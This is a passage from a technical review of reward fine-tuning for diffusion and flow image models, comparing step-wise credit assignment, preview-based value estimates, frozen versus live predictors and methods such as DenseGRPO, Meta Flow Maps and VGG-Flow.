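Savani and colleagues also tested crediting each step with later gains, discounted by 0.95 per step. For the first of ten steps, this puts 63% of the weight on the final reward and spreads the rest over the predictions in between. In the two-run example, it would give A's first step 0.32 and B's 0.39, which ranks them correctly. It did not significantly improve training. They describe the method as crediting later gains, but because their step numbers count down, the printed formula adds up gains from earlier steps. This is probably a notation error. If the description is right, the result suggests that inflated predictions were not a serious problem with PickScore and five-step completions, although the test covered only one reward and one set of prompts.

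The paper's evidence on the number of completion steps is inconsistent. According to the main text, one to three steps gave noisy scores and worse training, while six to ten gave negligible improvement over five. In the appendix's comparison of two, five and eight steps, all three were about equally good.

### DenseGRPO

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, had introduced a closely related method two months earlier. It also credits each step with its own gain, but it completes the images more carefully and adjusts the sampler's noise before training starts:

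1. Generate trial runs and calculate the gain for each step. Where positive and negative gains are about equally common, raise that step's noise slightly. Otherwise, lower it. Repeat, then fix the noise levels.
2. For each training prompt, generate 24 images in ten steps each.
3. Finish every noisy state with the deterministic sampler, in the best version using all the remaining steps, and score the result.
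4. Subtract successive scores to get the gains.
5. Compare each gain with the gains of the other 23 runs at the same step, and divide by their standard deviation.
6. Update the policy as Flow-GRPO does, with these credits in place of the final reward.

At Flow-GRPO's usual noise level, every run that Deng and colleagues plotted had a negative reward gain at one of the last steps. The added noise could only damage a nearly finished image, so training had no good example of that step to reinforce. The noise adjustment addresses this problem.

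DenseGRPO outperformed Flow-GRPO on all three training rewards, with the largest lead on PickScore.

| Training reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of rendered text | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 |

DenseGRPO achieved some of its improvement by sacrificing image quality. After training on GenEval, its images scored 3.83 on DeQA, a model that rates image quality, compared with 4.01 for Flow-GRPO and 4.07 before fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues think more accurate credit also makes the reward model easier to overfit. This differs from inflating a preview, because the finished images do score higher on the training reward.

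The number of completion steps mattered much more in DenseGRPO than in the appendix of Savani and colleagues. With one-step previews, DenseGRPO did worse than Flow-GRPO on PickScore. Two steps worked better, and using all the remaining steps worked best. Twenty training updates took 11 GPU-hours with one step, 13 with two and 19 with all of them, but full completion still gave the best results for the same GPU time.

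With full completion, a high intermediate score also belongs to an image the model can produce. If the deterministic completion of A's middle state scores 0.9, the model can reach that score from there by adding no more noise. Deng and colleagues sample this way after training, although with 40 steps in total instead of ten. The credit for A's first step is therefore reasonable for the deterministic sampler, even if the noisy training sampler usually makes the image worse. A high score for a one-step preview is weaker evidence, because there may be no sampler that produces the previewed image.

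To check their estimates, Deng and colleagues compared the scores of the completions with the final scores of the same runs. The differences were small, and the runs kept roughly the same ranking at every step. This is better evidence for the scores than for the gains, because two runs can keep their ranking if one had better starting noise, whereas the credit depends on small changes from step to step.

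Another variant credited each step with the score of the state it reached, without subtracting the earlier score, and it also beat Flow-GRPO. This is unsurprising given the baseline theorem, because the subtraction doesn't change the average update before normalisation. At least part of the benefit seems to come from scoring each step separately.

In *Know Your Step*, Yue, Ye and colleagues (2026) successfully use the same kind of credit with one-step previews. Their sampler makes a preview, adds fresh noise to it and predicts again, four times in all. Each preview therefore supplies the content of the next noisy image, whereas in DenseGRPO the preview is only a measurement. Training the image model Flux.1-dev using scores from only the last preview gave a PickScore of 21.77, compared with 22.02 for the last two previews and 22.46 for the last three. Across 1,000 prompts, the second preview's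 PickScore had a correlation of 0.68 with the final one, and the third's had a correlation of 0.84.

In their comparison, DenseGRPO reached a PickScore of 22.09, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 22.26. But DenseGRPO generated its training images in four steps and Flow-GRPO in ten, so the result does not contradict Deng and colleagues, who found a substantial advantage for DenseGRPO on the same model.

### The defence of greedy crediting

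Savani and colleagues defend greedy crediting by citing its speed and a theory of when greedy choices are nearly optimal. A reward is *monotone* if adding something never lowers it, and *submodular* if the same addition is worth less when more is already in place. For example, another smoke detector never reduces the area covered, but it adds less coverage in a house that already has ten. If a reward has both properties and the number of items to choose is fixed, always taking the item with the largest immediate gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

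*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), by Golovin and Krause, extends the greedy rule to settings where each choice reveals something before the next. The rule picks the item with the largest expected gain given what is known so far. According to Savani and colleagues, Kveton and others showed in 2025 that KL-regularised policy gradients based on stepwise gains can learn nearly optimal greedy policies when the reward is monotone and submodular.

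Savani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally verify submodularity for their image rewards. They rely instead on the observation that the average gain shrinks as denoising proceeds. This is weak evidence, because submodularity concerns the gain from the same addition made at different points, and an early denoising step is not the same action as a late one. The gains could also shrink because the possible outcomes converge and the predictions stop changing.

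The other assumption, monotonicity, looks false for the scores Stepwise-Flow-GRPO uses, because its example runs contain steps that lower the predicted score. Averaging the absolute size of the gains hides this, since a loss of 0.1 counts the same as a gain of 0.1. The theory also assumes that the gains are real, but some may come only from errors in the previews. The 63% guarantee therefore cannot be applied to Stepwise-Flow-GRPO.

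*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) normally credits a step with only its own gain, as greedy crediting does, but gives a cumulative reward to *turning points*, where the score's local direction changes to match the overall trend of the run. It does so on the grounds that these steps also influence later ones. In a run scoring 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, for instance, the second step turns a decline into a rise. Greedy crediting gives it 0.2, while the cumulative reward adds the next step's gain of 0.3, for a total of 0.5.

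Greedy crediting has stronger support from experiments than from theory. Both Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and DenseGRPO raised the scores of finished images faster than Flow-GRPO did. But both methods also score many extra predictions, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rule for assigning credit. A direct test would use the same predictions throughout and vary only how much credit each step receives for later gains. Savani and colleagues came closest to this with their discounted version, and they found no clear difference.

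## Frozen predictors and predictors that the policy can change

So far, we have treated a preview's score as a measurement of a noisy image. But in methods such as Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the predictor is *live*, meaning that updates to the policy also change the predictor. An update can then raise the score by changing the preview much more than the image.

### The shortcut in a single step

For example, a flow model that generates an image in 20 equal steps lowers the noise level by Δt = 0.05 in each step. One step moves the sample from x_t to x_t − Δt · v, where v is the velocity, whereas the preview is x_t − t · v. If an update changes the velocity at this state by δ, the sample after that step changes by Δt · δ and the preview changes by t · δ. At t = 0.8, the preview changes 16 times as much as the sample (0.8δ against 0.05δ). With equal steps, this ratio is the number of steps left. It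 falls to 1 at the last step, where the preview and the finished sample are the same.

The final effect depends on the later steps. If the update also changes the velocity by δ at each of them, and the network does not otherwise react to the shifted sample, the finished sample moves by the full 0.8δ. If the update changes only one step, the later steps may magnify or cancel the small shift.

In the two-point model, where every finished sample is +1 or −1, later steps can cancel the effect of a changed velocity. At t = 0.2 and x_t = 0.8, the outcome is practically settled. The velocity is −1, and both the preview and the finished sample are 1. Suppose an update changes the velocity to −2 at this step alone. The preview rises to 1.2. The sample moves to 0.90 instead of 0.85, but the remaining steps still take it to 1. If the reward is x, the estimated value has risen by 0.2 and the final reward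 has not changed.

These numbers illustrate what an update could do. They are not evidence that trained image models do it.

### How ReFL opens this route

Some methods follow the gradient of the preview's score directly into the network. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced one called ReFL (reward feedback learning), along with a reward model that they trained on about 137,000 comparisons between images. Each round of ReFL goes as follows:

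1. Update the image model on an example from its pretraining data, using the pretraining loss.
2. Choose a prompt, start from noise and denoise to a randomly chosen step without tracking gradients.
3. Run the network once more, this time tracking gradients, and compute the preview.
4. Score the preview and adjust the weights to raise the score.

Xu and colleagues worked with diffusion models. In a flow model, the gradient of the score with respect to the velocity would be −t · ∇r(x̂_0). This gradient accounts for the velocity's effect on the preview but not for the later steps, so it is the same whether those steps would preserve the change or cancel it.

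With a 40-step sampler, ReFL picks a step between 30 and 40. Xu and colleagues found that previews from the first 15 steps all scored low. Better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. Xu and colleagues say they avoid earlier steps because the scores are hard to interpret, not because the network might exploit them.

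The restriction also limits the shortcut. In a flow model with 40 equal steps, the preview moves 40 times as far as the sample at the first step, but at most 10 times as far once 30 steps are done. Training on the last step alone would make the two move the same distance, but Xu and colleagues found that this was very unstable and gave bad results.

Two other parts of ReFL probably limit the shortcut, though neither rules it out. ReFL picks the step at random, so training changes the velocity at all the late noise levels, and later steps can carry out some of the change the preview shows. The pretraining loss pulls the preview back towards an average of possible images. Liu and colleagues report that ReFL easily leads to reward hacking, but flaws in the reward model could explain that equally well.

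### What a stop-gradient closes

A stop-gradient on the velocity changes the preview formula to

x̂_0 = x_t − t · sg(v(x_t, t)),

where sg tells the training software to treat v as a constant. The preview has the same value as before, but its score no longer has a gradient through the velocity. The policy gradient that Savani and colleagues use has this property without any special instruction, because it treats each score as a plain number.

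New weights can raise the estimated value by changing which noisy images the policy reaches or by changing the preview of a given noisy image. A stop-gradient keeps only the first effect in the update.

Even so, an update may still raise the preview's score directly. Liu and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the velocity inside the preview and report that it improved results. They then train the difference between the new velocity and the pretrained one to match

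−β · (1 − t)² · ∇r(x̂_0),

plus a learned correction, where β sets the strength of the reward. Apart from the correction, ReFL pushes the velocity in exactly this direction. Both methods therefore change the velocity in a way that raises the preview's score, although only ReFL gets there by differentiating through the preview.

The two methods differ in the size of the change and where it occurs. The factor t in ReFL's gradient is largest at high noise, where previews are worst. Liu and colleagues' factor, (1 − t)², is smallest there, rising from 0.04 at t = 0.8 to 0.64 at t = 0.2. They also set a target for the change, whereas ReFL's reward term continues to drive the change as long as the score can rise. Because they train on steps from the whole path, the later steps change as well.

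A stop-gradient also applies only within one update. Afterwards the network has new weights and produces new previews, so the predictor is still live.

### The case for freezing

The soft value depends on the reference model and not on the current policy, so a frozen copy of the reference model is the right predictor throughout fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for any given finished image, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective passes through the same noisy images with the same probabilities as the reference model. Fine-tuning therefore only has to change how often each finished image appears.

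Freezing the predictor also prevents the simplest form of the shortcut. If the policy changes its velocity by δ, the next noisy image moves by Δt · δ, and the frozen predictor's preview changes only because the image moved.

A frozen preview still has a Jensen gap. Two papers from early 2026 address this with networks that can sample many possible endpoints from a noisy image, each in one step.

### Meta Flow Maps

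In *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) train a network that takes a noisy image and a fresh sample of noise, and outputs one finished image that the noisy image could become. Different noise samples give different finished images, and a perfectly trained network would produce each one with the probability that the reference model gives it.

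For each noisy image, the training relies on a flow that carries pure noise to the distribution of that image's possible endpoints. An existing technique, GLASS Flows, derives the flow's velocity from the pretrained model without further training. Following the flow takes many steps, so Potaptchik and colleagues train the map to reach the end in one.

With N endpoints x¹, …, x^N drawn from x_t, the estimate of the soft value is

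V(x_t) ≈ α log[(1/N) · Σ_i exp(r(x^i)/α)].

Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of r(x^i) with respect to x_t, where the weight w_i is proportional to exp(r(x^i)/α) and the weights sum to 1. If the reward has no gradient, another estimator needs only the scores:

∇V(x_t) ≈ α · (1 − t)/t² · (Σ_i w_i x^i − x̂_0).

The difference in brackets points from the average endpoint to the average of the endpoints weighted by reward.

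These estimators are *consistent*, meaning they approach the true value as N grows, but they are biased at any finite N. In the two-point model with reward x, α = 1 and x_t = 0, the soft value is 0.43. With one draw, the estimator only estimates the expected reward, and it averages 0. It averages 0.22 with two draws and 0.34 with four.

In fine-tuning, the best change in velocity is a ratio of two averages, and estimating it with a ratio of sample averages introduces bias. Potaptchik and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying through by the denominator, which leaves a condition made of plain averages that they can estimate without bias from even one endpoint. The noisy images can come from any source that covers the space, so they add noise to real images and don't need samples from the current policy. The proof assumes a perfect map, so any error in the map carries over to the fine-tuned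 model.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they tested the value estimates on noisy pictures of tabby cats. They computed the reference values from 200 completions of 200 steps each. The map's estimates correlated better with the reference values than estimates from GLASS Flows did, at every noise level and amount of compute they tried. The advantage was largest when each endpoint took one network evaluation.

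They also used the gradient to steer sampling without changing the model. Steering with one endpoint per step produced higher rewards than generating 1,000 images and keeping the best, and used less than a hundredth of the network evaluations. This held for all three preference models they tried. Steering by one preference model did not lower the scores from the others, which makes it less likely that the gains came from flaws in a single scorer.

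The fine-tuning results support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Training on HPSv2 steadily raised the scores from HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore at three reward strengths. The experiment compared reward strengths, so it doesn't show whether a live predictor would have done better or worse.

The map generates lower-quality images than the deterministic model it was built from. Its one-step FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), was 3.72, compared with 2.16 for the deterministic model. Potaptchik and colleagues prove that steering error shrinks as the number of endpoints and steps grows, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the bound is of little use for images.

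### Diamond Maps

Holderrieth and colleagues independently developed nearly the same map, which they call Posterior Diamond Maps, with the same estimator of the soft value. Their second design, Weighted Diamond Maps, requires no new training. It uses an ordinary network that maps each noisy image x_t to a single endpoint, and it produces varied endpoints by adding noise to x_t before applying the network.

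These endpoints do not have the right probabilities, because extra noise can lead to images that x_t could hardly have come from. A correction lowers the weight of an endpoint z through the term

−‖x_t − (1 − t) · z‖²/(2t²),

which is close to zero if x_t is a plausible noisy version of z and very negative if it isn't. With some further corrections, the estimator of the gradient is consistent. Holderrieth and colleagues illustrate the need for the correction with a reward for blueness. Without it, nearly the whole picture turned blue, while the corrected version stayed more realistic.

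On GenEval, Weighted Diamond Maps raised the score of the small image model SANA-Sprint from 0.70 to 0.83, taking 10 seconds per image. Choosing the best of many samples reached 0.79 in 15 seconds. With a fast version of the larger model FLUX, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but the time per image rose from 11 to 483 seconds.

These high-resolution tests did not use the full, consistent estimator. Some of its correction terms grow with the number of dimensions and overwhelm the reward, so Holderrieth and colleagues weighted the endpoints by reward alone and rescaled the gradient terms to a common size. The results still support drawing several endpoints.

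Holderrieth and colleagues also note a limit of every estimate of this kind. If high-reward images are very rare under the pretrained model, almost none of the sampled endpoints will have high reward, and the variance becomes very large. The few high-reward endpoints can contribute most of the average in the soft value.

### Where a frozen predictor fails

The case for freezing assumes that the predictor is accurate wherever the policy goes. How far the policy moves from the reference model depends on α. Uehara and colleagues show that the best policy reaches each noisy image with probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(V/α). If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the best policy therefore reaches no noisy image more than exp(1/α) times as often as the reference model does, and the predictor's mean squared error can grow by at most the same factor.

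At α = 1 this factor is 2.7, so a predictor that is accurate for the reference model stays fairly accurate. At α = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so the policy could generate mostly images that were almost absent from the predictor's training data. The bound also applies only to the best policy, and a policy partway through training could differ more from the reference model.

Without a penalty, there is no bound. Uehara and colleagues point out that as α shrinks towards zero, the target becomes the best image that the pretrained model could produce, but at α = 0 the best image may be one that it could never produce. They worry that reward models are unreliable on such images. The same argument should apply to a frozen predictor, because it too learned only from the pretraining data, but this is an inference, and they did not measure it.

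Unregularised training also needs a different value, that of the current policy. Suppose the reference model draws hands badly. Its completions of a noisy image get an average reward of 0.2 if the image shows a person waving and 0.5 if the person's hands are in their pockets. Fine-tuning then raises the average for the waving image to 0.9 and leaves the other at 0.5. A policy gradient based on the current policy's value would now encourage waving, but a frozen predictor would still discourage it, even if it perfectly estimated the reference model's average reward.

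A frozen value estimate is still useful at first, because a policy that always takes the step with the highest expected reward under reference completions does at least as well as the reference model. For the policy to improve beyond that point, the estimate has to reflect what the policy has learned. Periodically replacing the frozen copy, as with target networks for critics, is a compromise that slows the feedback without removing it.

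### Hiding an incentive and removing it

If a frozen predictor is too inaccurate, we need to know how much a stop-gradient protects a live one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines some useful terms. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise measured performance. It is *revealed* if the system would tend to learn the behaviour given enough training and capacity, and *hidden* otherwise.

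If preview scores measure performance, a predictor that changes with the policy creates an incentive to change the previews. A stop-gradient keeps this incentive out of the update but doesn't remove it. Freezing the predictor does remove it, although the policy can still learn to reach noisy images that the frozen predictor overrates.

| Method | Update follows the preview's gradient into the weights | Update changes later previews | Update can make overrated noisy images more likely |
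|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| Reward gains, live previews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward gains, frozen previews | No | No | Yes |

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners act on incentives that are meant to stay hidden from them. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Defecting earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next reward by 1. The learner is supposed to consider only the current reward, so it should defect.

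With an ordinary policy gradient, the learner almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner's update still ignored future rewards, but those rewards affected which learners were copied.

This can also happen without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with a discount of 0 and no population cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last choice, so most of its rewards for cooperating came after it had already cooperated, and most of its rewards for defecting came after it had defected. That correlation made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

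For previews, the closest parallel is choosing learning rates or saved versions of the model by their preview scores. This would favor a run whose updates happened to inflate its previews, even if every update used a stop-gradient. Choosing by the rewards of finished images would avoid this problem. The parallel is limited because Krueger and colleagues built their tests to contain the incentive, and ordinary gradient training passed them. The tests show that a hidden incentive can resurface when the training procedure changes, but they don't show that it usually does.

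They also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the changes each learner makes mostly benefit another learner. It brought cooperation down to near the normal level in most settings but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The equivalent for previews would be to score each model's noisy images with a different model's predictor. That would weaken the link between a model's update and the scores it later receives, but errors common to both models would remain.

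In *reward tampering*, a related idea, a system raises its measured reward by interfering with whatever produces the measurement. Krueger and colleagues, citing work by Everitt and Hutter, give the example of selecting news articles that manipulate users' interests. A live preview allows a narrower version. The policy cannot alter the reward model, whose weights are fixed, but it can alter the predicted image that the reward model scores. Scoring the finished image instead prevents this and leaves only the reward model's own flaws to exploit.

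### Stable and optimal predictions

A live predictor could also be retrained regularly on the images that the current policy finishes. Research on *performative prediction*, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts, describes where such retraining leads. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely.

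"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals. A predictor is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor for the data that result from using it, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each predictor is measured on the data that result from using that predictor.

A biased coin shows how the stable point and the optimal point can differ. The chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ and the prediction is 0.5 + θ, so a higher prediction makes heads more likely. (In the full example, a second type of coin mirrors this one.) Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, towards the stable point of 0.25, where the prediction and the true chance are both 0.75. The optimal θ is one third, where the prediction is 0.833 but the true chance is only 0.767. The expected squared error is still lower there, at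 0.183 compared with 0.188, because the more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

The optimal predictor is thus inaccurate by design. In image generation, the easiest policy to predict is one that draws the same image every time, so training the policy to reduce preview error would reward a loss of variety. Retraining the predictor while holding the policy fixed avoids that incentive and aims for a stable point instead. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that stability is preferable for practical reasons, because it is easier to certify and the main algorithms need only retraining.

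But a stable predictor may still be a bad one. To be stable, it only has to be the best predictor for the data it produces, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that those data cannot refute it. For example, if a predictor underrates pictures with hands and the policy stops drawing hands, no finished image will reveal the mistake.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable point can be the worst possible choice. In one version of their example, the model is a number θ, the data point it produces is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0. But with θ's effect on z included, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

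Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges and the stable and optimal points are close together. The loss must be strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. Neural networks do not generally meet the first condition. The second can also fail. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps in the data are common when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold. A method that keeps only the highest-scoring preview can cause the same kind of jump.

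The theory also assumes that someone retrains the predictor on the outcomes, but reward fine-tuning usually doesn't do this for previews. ReFL's pretraining loss comes closest, but it fits the network to existing images, not to those the current policy produces. With only a stop-gradient, a live preview still changes as a side effect of training the policy, but nothing in the update makes it match the finished images.

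## What the diffusion fine-tuning experiments show

Experiments that fine-tune image models on preview scores usually vary several things at once, such as the value estimate, the penalty and the learning rate, so it is hard to tell how much harm the previews do. Training can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to previews. If a reward model gives high scores to unnatural images, training on those scores will produce such images even if the reward model scores only finished images.

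Most of the useful evidence comes from methods that follow the gradient of a preview's score, as ReFL does. One of these, VGG-Flow, adds a learned correction for the preview's errors, so it also tests whether training can remove the bias.

### How VGG-Flow works

VGG-Flow fine-tunes a flow model that generates images deterministically. Liu and colleagues start from an objective that rewards the finished image and charges for every change to the velocity along the way:

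maximise r(x_0) − (λ/2) · ∫ ‖v(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)‖² dt,

averaged over the starting noise. Here v_ref is the reference model's velocity and λ sets the size of the charge. The charge replaces the KL penalty, which has no useful value for two deterministic samplers. The value V(x_t) is the highest reward, minus the charges still to come, that any choice of velocity could achieve from x_t.

The best change in velocity follows from looking at one short step of length Δt. Changing the velocity by δ moves the next image by −Δt · δ. This changes the value by −Δt · ∇V · δ and costs Δt · (λ/2)‖δ‖². The gain minus the cost is largest at

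δ = −β∇V, where β = 1/λ.

The method therefore needs only the gradient of the value, not the value itself. It estimates this gradient as

G(x_t, t) = (1 − t)² · ∇r(x̂_0) + c(x_t, t).

The first term is the gradient of the preview's reward, with a weight that shrinks as the noise increases. The second is the learned correction, which comes from a separate, smaller network. Two losses train it:

- The *boundary loss* requires G to equal ∇r(x_0) at t = 0, where the image is finished.
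- The *consistency loss* requires the gradients at neighbouring noise levels to agree. As denoising proceeds, the reference velocity stretches, shrinks or turns any small shift in x_t. G has to change in step, so that the shift is worth the same amount at every noise level. Along the fine-tuned path, this means dG/dt = −(∇v_ref)ᵀG, and the loss is the squared violation of this equation.

The consistency loss is a form of bootstrapping, while the boundary loss ties the estimates to the actual reward.

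Each round of training has three stages:

1. Generate images in 20 deterministic steps, and pick one noisy image from each fifth of every run.
2. Update the correction using the consistency loss plus 10,000 times the boundary loss.
3. Train the velocity towards v_ref − βG, treating G as a constant.

To save memory, Liu and colleagues approximate some derivatives with finite differences and leave out second-order gradients. They acknowledge that this introduces bias.

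### The comparison on Stable Diffusion 3

Liu and colleagues compared VGG-Flow with ReFL, DRaFT and Adjoint Matching on Stable Diffusion 3, using 400 updates and three random seeds. DRaFT scores the finished image and follows the gradient back through the last few denoising steps. Adjoint Matching carries the gradient at the finished image back along the whole path. The diversity figures measure how much images differ according to DreamSim, a model of visual similarity.

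| Method | Image it scores | Aesthetic Score | Diversity | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | – | 5.99 | 23.12 | 0.280 | 22.42 |
| ReFL | Preview | 10.00 | 5.59 | 0.387 | 14.08 |
| DRaFT | Finished image | 9.54 | 7.78 | 0.376 | 15.05 |
| Adjoint Matching | Finished image | 6.87 | 22.34 | 0.359 | 14.11 |
| VGG-Flow | Preview | 8.24 | 22.12 | 0.386 | 18.40 |

Each pair of columns comes from separate training on that reward. Aesthetic Score rates how attractive an image is and ignores the prompt. ReFL raised this score the most but lost about three quarters of the original diversity, while VGG-Flow made a smaller gain and lost almost none. According to Liu and colleagues, a score near 9 typically means the model has forgotten what it learned in pretraining.

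On HPSv2, ReFL and VGG-Flow reached nearly the same reward, which makes their diversity easier to compare. VGG-Flow still kept more diversity, but its lead was much smaller. The result for PickScore was similar. ReFL had a reward of 23.19 and diversity of 17.71, while VGG-Flow had a reward of 23.21 and diversity of 20.93.

These differences don't isolate the effect of previews, because both methods use them. ReFL only maximised the reward, whereas VGG-Flow also penalised changes to the velocity, gave noisy steps less weight and used a learning rate five times ReFL's.

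DRaFT's results suggest that the reward model contributed more than the preview to the loss of diversity. DRaFT scored only finished images, yet its diversity fell almost as far as ReFL's. ReFL also took its previews from the last quarter of the denoising steps, where a preview is close to the finished image. Both methods produced images that Aesthetic Score actually rates highly.

*Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in earlier experiments, which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 200 updates. ReFL raised Aesthetic Score from 5.83 to 9.53, while diversity fell from 35.91 to 8.20. A version of DRaFT that follows the gradient through only the last step reached a score of 10.16, with diversity of 4.24. Neither method included a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The ReFL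 runs also omitted its usual pretraining loss, so they may understate how well the original method preserves diversity.

Comparing VGG-Flow with one of its variants comes closer to isolating the effect of the preview. The variant starts from the reward gradient at the finished image and solves for ∇V backwards through the denoising steps. In theory, this gives the same gradient as a perfect correction would, without any preview. In practice, the variant reached an Aesthetic Score of 7.52 and a diversity of 11.17, both worse than VGG-Flow's. Liu and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate when solving the equation backwards. The learning rates also differed, so the preview may not explain all of VGG-Flow's lead.

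### The correction that shrank to nothing

Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They showed that many fine-tuning methods train a model towards the same kind of target, the reference model's output plus a weighted estimate of the value gradient. This let them replace one part of a method at a time.

They studied VGG-Flow and its predecessor, Residual ∇-DB, which the 2024 paper introduced for diffusion models. Residual ∇-DB comes from research on *GFlowNets*, models trained to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward. Residual ∇-DB multiplies that reward by the reference model's probability, so it has the same target distribution as the KL-regularised objective.

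Learning the value gradient from scratch is slow when denoising takes 50 steps. Residual ∇-DB speeds this up with a *forward-looking parametrisation*, which starts from the preview's gradient and learns only the remainder:

∇V(x_t)/α ≈ γ_t · ∇r(x̂_0)/α + c(x_t).

The gradients are with respect to x_t. The weight γ_t rises from near 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, where the correction c should be zero. Liu and colleagues note that this gives training a better starting point than a random or zero estimate would.

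Lee and colleagues ran both methods from their original code, with Aesthetic Score as the reward. In both methods, the correction was negligible compared with the preview's gradient throughout denoising. Removing the correction network shortened training and left the trade-offs between reward, diversity and closeness to the reference model largely unchanged. These comparisons are averages over three seeds.

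In a later experiment, however, Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv2.1, a newer version of HPSv2, and VGG-Flow gained slightly more reward for a given drift from the reference model when it kept its correction. They doubt that the correction is essential, because VGG-Flow's results varied more between seeds than those of any other baseline. Diversity was, if anything, slightly better without the correction, and the correction roughly doubled the memory needed.

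Their explanation for the collapse is that the correction has too little to learn from. The correction should be zero at the finished image (t = 0), and a network that outputs zero everywhere meets that requirement. The correction networks also start with outputs close to zero. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so training one to output zero at t = 0 tends to keep its output small at other noise levels too.

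VGG-Flow's consistency loss gives the correction some supervision at intermediate steps, although Lee and colleagues describe the correction as having none. But the boundary loss has 10,000 times the weight, so an update that builds a useful correction at high noise is heavily penalised if it also slightly changes the output at t = 0. This probably helps keep the correction small, but the experiments did not test it directly.

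A useful correction would often have to be large. Suppose the reward is linear and the reference velocity is the same for every image. The preview's gradient is then exactly right, and the true value gradient is the same at every noise level. But at t = 0.8, the weight (1 − t)² keeps only 4% of that gradient, so the correction must supply the other 96%. If the correction stays near zero, the model learns very little from the reward at the noisy steps, even with an exact preview gradient. The collapse therefore leaves both the preview's bias and the effect of the time weight uncorrected.

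These results don't rule out that a critic can learn the missing part of the value. The stitched value model described earlier learned from the scores of real images at many noise levels, so outputting zero was not an easy solution for it. Lee and colleagues suggest that better bootstrapped or consistency-based targets might also keep a correction from collapsing.

### Gradients from the finished image

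Without a working correction, both methods rely on biased previews, yet both performed well in their original tests. Lee and colleagues give two reasons why the bias did not show up there.

The original tests used rewards that depend little on the noisy steps, such as Aesthetic Score, or HPSv2 with prompts for photos and paintings. The time weights also shrink the preview's gradient at high noise, where the preview is least accurate. Training therefore relied mostly on accurate previews, which was enough for these rewards.

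Lee and colleagues then trained on HPSv2.1 with prompts from GenEval, which specify objects, their number and their positions. A model has to determine much of this while the image is still noisy. The original methods did much worse on this task. The researchers replaced the preview's gradient with the reward gradient at the finished image from the same run, and gave noisy steps more weight. In VGG-Flow, they changed the weight from (1 − t)² to (1 − t)/2, which raised the weight of a step at t = 0.8 from one sixteenth to one quarter of the weight of a step at t = 0.2.

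Reward rose substantially faster with both changes, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The reward gained for a given drift from the reference model remained competitive.

To test whether the weighting explained the improvement, they also trained versions of VGG-Flow that kept the preview's gradient but used a weight of 1 − t or (1 − t)/2. The version with finished-image gradients still did substantially better. A matched test of Residual ∇-DB gave the same result, and the finished-image gradient also gained more reward for a given drift. This is the clearest evidence that the previews themselves were limiting training, because the reward model, prompts and time weights were the same.

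However, the test does not identify what was wrong with the previews, because using the finished image avoids several possible problems at once. The previews may be misleading because of the Jensen gap or because the sampler's path bends. The reward model may also give unreliable gradients for blurred images unlike those it was trained on. And both methods predict with the model they are training, so the predictor itself may have become worse.

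Using a model's own predictions as the value estimate does not prevent the model from exploiting the reward model's errors on finished images. Lee and colleagues say their changes do not eliminate reward hacking. They checked whether the faster gains came from more reward hacking and found no sign that they did, since diversity at a given reward was no worse than with the original methods.

### The finished-image gradient is also an approximation

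The exact gradient measures how a small change to x_t would affect the reward of the finished image. By the chain rule, it is

∇_{x_t} r(x_0) = (∂x_0/∂x_t)ᵀ · ∇r(x_0).

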